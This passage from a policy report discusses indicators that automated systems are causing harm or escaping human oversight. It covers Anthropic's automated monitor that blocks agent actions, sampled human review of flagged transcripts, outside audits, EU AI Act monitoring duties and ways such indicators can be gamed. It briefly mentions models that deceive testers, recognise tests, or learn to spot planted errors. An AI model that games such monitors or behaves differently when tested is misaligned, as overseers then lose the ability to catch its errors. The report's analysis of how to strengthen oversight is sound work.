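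The share of rated conversations with these problems rose between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest subjects. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the gap had widened or more vulnerable people had started to rate their conversations. They had to use rated conversations for the trend because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. Anthropic could avoid this problem by scoring a random sample of ordinary conversations every month and keeping only the totals.

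The classifier needs closer checking too. More than 95% of its ratings were within one point of a human rating on a four-point scale from "none" to "severe". This test is lenient because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one point on everything except the severe cases. The researchers have published the instructions they gave the classifier, so other companies could repeat the study and outsiders could test the method.

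### How much of its own research Anthropic has automated

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing figures on its internal use of AI in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its R&D Automation Index runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does all of it without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude had reached AL4 in 26% of the company's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

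The index measures how much work people delegate, but not whether the work is good or whether supervisors would notice if it weren't. Anthropic calculated it from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, and the lack of a standard method. A new version of Claude might rate the same work differently than the previous one did. Anthropic could check this by having every new version rate the same set of old tasks.

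Human ratings would help, but they can be poorly calibrated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of this kind. People who rate a random sample of tasks should therefore work from the records, without seeing Claude's ratings.

Anthropic also published figures that resemble an override rate. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time, and an automated monitor checks every action before it runs. In August the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 decisions, or more than 20,000 out of over a billion. Outsiders would need the monitor's catch rate to know whether it stopped most of the dangerous ones.

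Another automated system checks the agents' work afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Business Today reports that one or two in every 1,000 transcripts are flagged, so people see roughly one in every one or two million. Reviewers see the transcripts the system rates most suspicious, but not the problems it misses. To be 95% confident that fewer than one unflagged transcript in 1,000 contained a serious problem, they would have to read about 3,000 unflagged transcripts chosen at random and find no serious problems. At 50 a week that would take more than a year, but a larger team could do it in a month.

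Outside evaluators can check a company's figures, but they may not be able to publish their evidence. Anthropic provided internal data and staff interviews for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). AP (2026) reported that the assessment found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

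Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR had kept the right to say that material was redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Other auditors could copy this arrangement, which at least lets readers see where a conclusion rests on evidence they can't examine.

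### What EU law will require

Public information about automated AI research comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The EU's AI Act will make some monitoring compulsory for high-risk systems. Developers will have to collect and analyse data on how these systems perform throughout their use, a duty known as post-market monitoring. Where relevant, they must also examine how their systems interact with other AI systems. Organisations that use high-risk systems will have to monitor them, put competent people in charge of oversight and keep logs for at least six months.

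The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and welfare decisions. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

Developers will also have to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers will usually have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but less time for deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents.

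An incident report comes after the harm, and only if somebody connects the harm with the system. The maker of the American health algorithm apparently hadn't noticed the fault, so it would have had nothing to report. Performance monitoring could reveal a problem earlier, but only if developers check the system against its goal as well as its proxy.

The act requires human oversight without requiring organisations to publish an override rate or test a catch rate. Social media feeds are mostly outside its high-risk category and come under the audits that the Digital Services Act requires. Together, the schemes cover the four signs only in part:

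| Scheme | Proxy gap | Overrides | Audits | Unexplained interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures of AI's role in society | No | Partly, through unsupervised spending | No | Partly, through links between the economy and politics |
| Loss-of-control warning levels | Partly, for individual models | No | Partly, through models that deceive testers | Partly, through AI systems that coordinate |
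| Financial Stability Board indicators | No | No | Partly, through weaknesses in models and data | Partly, through similar market behaviour |
| DSA Transparency Database and appeal figures | No | Partly, through reversals on appeal | No | No |
| Study of Claude conversations | Yes, for one company | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's R&D figures | No | Partly, without a catch rate | Partly, through outside evaluators | Partly, through monitoring across agents |
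| EU AI Act | Partly, if developers measure the goal | Partly, without a required rate | Partly, through logs and documents | Partly, where relevant |

### Which combinations are hard to explain away?

Each sign has an innocent explanation, but that explanation can usually be checked against the other measures. If overrides are falling because the system has improved, reviewers should still catch planted errors and the independent measure should improve. If the catch rate falls and the independent measure worsens, a better system can't explain the drop in overrides. A recession could explain the worse outcomes, but it wouldn't make reviewers miss planted errors.

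| Readings over the same period | Most likely explanation | What to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides fall, the catch rate holds and the independent measure improves | The system has improved | Planted errors that have become too easy |
| Overrides and the catch rate fall, but the independent measure holds | Reviewers have stopped checking a system that still works | Harm that hasn't had time to appear |
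| Overrides and the catch rate fall, and the independent measure worsens | More errors are getting through and doing harm | A separate cause of the worse outcomes |
| The proxy rises, and the independent measure worsens only where the system operates | Misaligned optimisation | Other differences between the places compared |
| More audits lack evidence for an opinion, and a larger share of interactions stays unexplained | People understand their systems less | Stricter auditors, or better reporting that uncovers obscure events |
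| The proxy rises, the independent measure worsens and known faults take longer to correct | Possible steering | Unusually hard faults or a temporary shortage of staff |

In the second row, nothing has gone wrong yet, but the organisation can no longer tell if something does. It can still fix this easily by giving reviewers fewer cases or more time. Only the last row covers all three requirements for steering. It includes the time between identifying a fault and confirming its repair, which none of the schemes records.

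Several signs together can be much stronger evidence of harm than one alone. As a hypothetical example, suppose one system in 100 does serious harm, and each sign appears in 80% of harmful systems and 20% of harmless ones. One sign raises the probability of serious harm from 1% to about 4%, two raise it to 14% and three to 39%.

This calculation treats the signs as independent evidence. If a staff shortage can produce all three at once, together they may be little stronger evidence than one alone. It is therefore better for different people to collect them from different data. If the same office reports the overrides, chooses the planted errors and measures the outcomes, one mistake or motive can affect all three.

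### What to record and when to act

An agency could start with these records and triggers:

| Sign | What to record | Who holds the data | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widening proxy gap | The proxy and an independent measure, with a comparison group | The operator holds the proxy; a statistics office or outside researchers should hold the independent measure | The proxy rises while the independent measure falls for two periods running, relative to the comparison group | Stop optimising harder, investigate, and change the proxy before continuing |
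| Falling overrides | The override rate, the share of outputs reviewed and the catch rate | The operator holds the first two; an inspector should plant the errors | The catch rate falls by half | Cut each reviewer's workload and have experts re-check a random sample |
| Failed or impossible audits | Obligations without an opinion, with reasons, and the share of faults with confirmed repairs | Auditors and the regulator | The same obligation lacks evidence two years running, or a serious fault remains | Forbid wider use until an auditor can check it |
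| Unexplained interactions | The rate per unit of activity and the share unexplained after 30, 90 and 180 days | Exchanges, platforms and companies that run agents | Any severe event, or a rising share for two years | Pause after a severe event; otherwise limit the systems' speed or permissions |

No study has tested these triggers, so an agency would have to adjust them as it learned how often they gave false alarms. A trigger for a child-protection system should probably be more sensitive than one for software that sorts post. When outcomes take years to appear, the agency has to rely on the catch rate for earlier warning.

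Every trigger also needs a named person who must respond by a deadline and who doesn't depend on the system's success. Robodebt's managers had a measurement of its errors before launch and went ahead anyway. Officials would have found that figure harder to ignore if it had also gone to a legal adviser outside the department who could stop the letters until someone explained it.

### Can the indicators be gamed?

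The main objection to tracking these indicators is that they are proxies too. Once a high reading can stop a profitable product, managers will look for ways to lower the reading without fixing the product. The naviHealth case shows how a manager can control the override rate by giving staff a target.

AI companies could face the same temptation over limits on their models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for developers to adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and a lower loss generally means a stronger model. Developers would agree not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

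Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still make its model more capable by doing more reinforcement learning. Pachocki's proposal includes measurements besides loss, which would make evading the limit harder.

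Companies could also game Anthropic's index. AL3 and AL4 differ partly in whether a person directs the work closely or only supervises it. A company that wanted to appear cautious could have staff send a few more instructions during each task, which might lower the reading without giving staff any more control.

One possible remedy is to rotate the measures. A regulator could define ten ways to measure whether a welfare system serves claimants, then draw three at random after each year ends. If the agency had gamed three of the ten, the regulator would have a one in 120 chance of drawing exactly those three. Rotation would make results harder to compare between years, so the regulator would need to keep at least one measure constant. Rotation fails if all ten measures omit the same thing, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model implies.

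Secret planted errors are harder to game than a published target, because the simplest way to catch them is to check the work properly. But the secret can leak, and reviewers can learn what planted errors look like. AI reviewers may become especially good at this, much as language models learn to recognise tests. Inspectors would have to keep writing new errors, ideally by copying real mistakes found in random re-checks. Secrecy also prevents the public from judging whether a test was too easy. Inspectors could solve that by publishing the errors once they stop using them.

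A company finds it harder to change data quietly when outsiders hold it, and it can't revise figures that a statistics office collects itself. This works less well for information only the company has, because outsiders then depend on the company for access and for permission to publish, as METR did. The company may also pay them and be able to replace them, as X replaced an auditor that had criticised it. A regulator could reduce this pressure by choosing the auditor and paying it from a fee on the whole industry, although the industry can also lobby the regulator.

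The outsiders also need enough skill to understand what they receive. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that the data infrastructure for tracking AI's effects is struggling to keep up. Sahoo's *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026) argues that procedures for contesting automated decisions need the same human expertise that automation erodes, so they could be weakest when people need them most. In Sahoo's simulation, such procedures delay an irreversible loss of human capacity by roughly a decade but don't prevent it. The timing depends on the model's assumptions and isn't a forecast, but the argument is still a good reason to fund inspectors separately and have them practise without AI help.

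Some gaming will probably remain, but it doesn't make every indicator useless. A manager can lower the override rate with a memo. Making the combined readings look healthy would also require misleading the inspector who plants errors and the statistics office that surveys claimants, which may at some point be harder than fixing the system.

### What false alarms cost

More indicators also mean more false alarms. Suppose a regulator watches 100 harmless systems and tests each for all four signs every quarter, with a 5% chance of a false alarm per test. That is 1,600 tests and about 80 false alarms a year. If the regulator acts only when the same alarm sounds two quarters running, the number falls to about four, provided the errors are independent. But the regulator then has to wait another quarter before acting, and if each test detects 80% of real problems, only 64% will be detected twice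 in a row.

Pausing a useful system can hurt people. A welfare office that stops its software may pay people late, and a hospital that turns off an accurate tumour detector may miss cancers. Frequent false alarms can also lead staff to dismiss real ones, much as Claude Code's testers approved more dangerous commands after a long run of permission requests.

A simple rule is to pause when the probability that the system is harmful, multiplied by the harm a pause would then prevent, exceeds the cost of pausing. If a pause costs €1 million and would prevent €20 million of harm if the system is harmful, it is worthwhile once that probability exceeds 5%. With the invented figures above, the probability is about 4% after one sign, which would justify a closer look, and 14% after two independent signs, which would justify a pause.

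The rule makes preparation valuable, because anything that makes a pause less disruptive also reduces the evidence needed to order one. Ofqual's grading algorithm was easy to abandon partly because the teachers' grades were ready to use. An agency that keeps its previous software working, and enough staff who can decide cases manually, can respond to weaker warnings.
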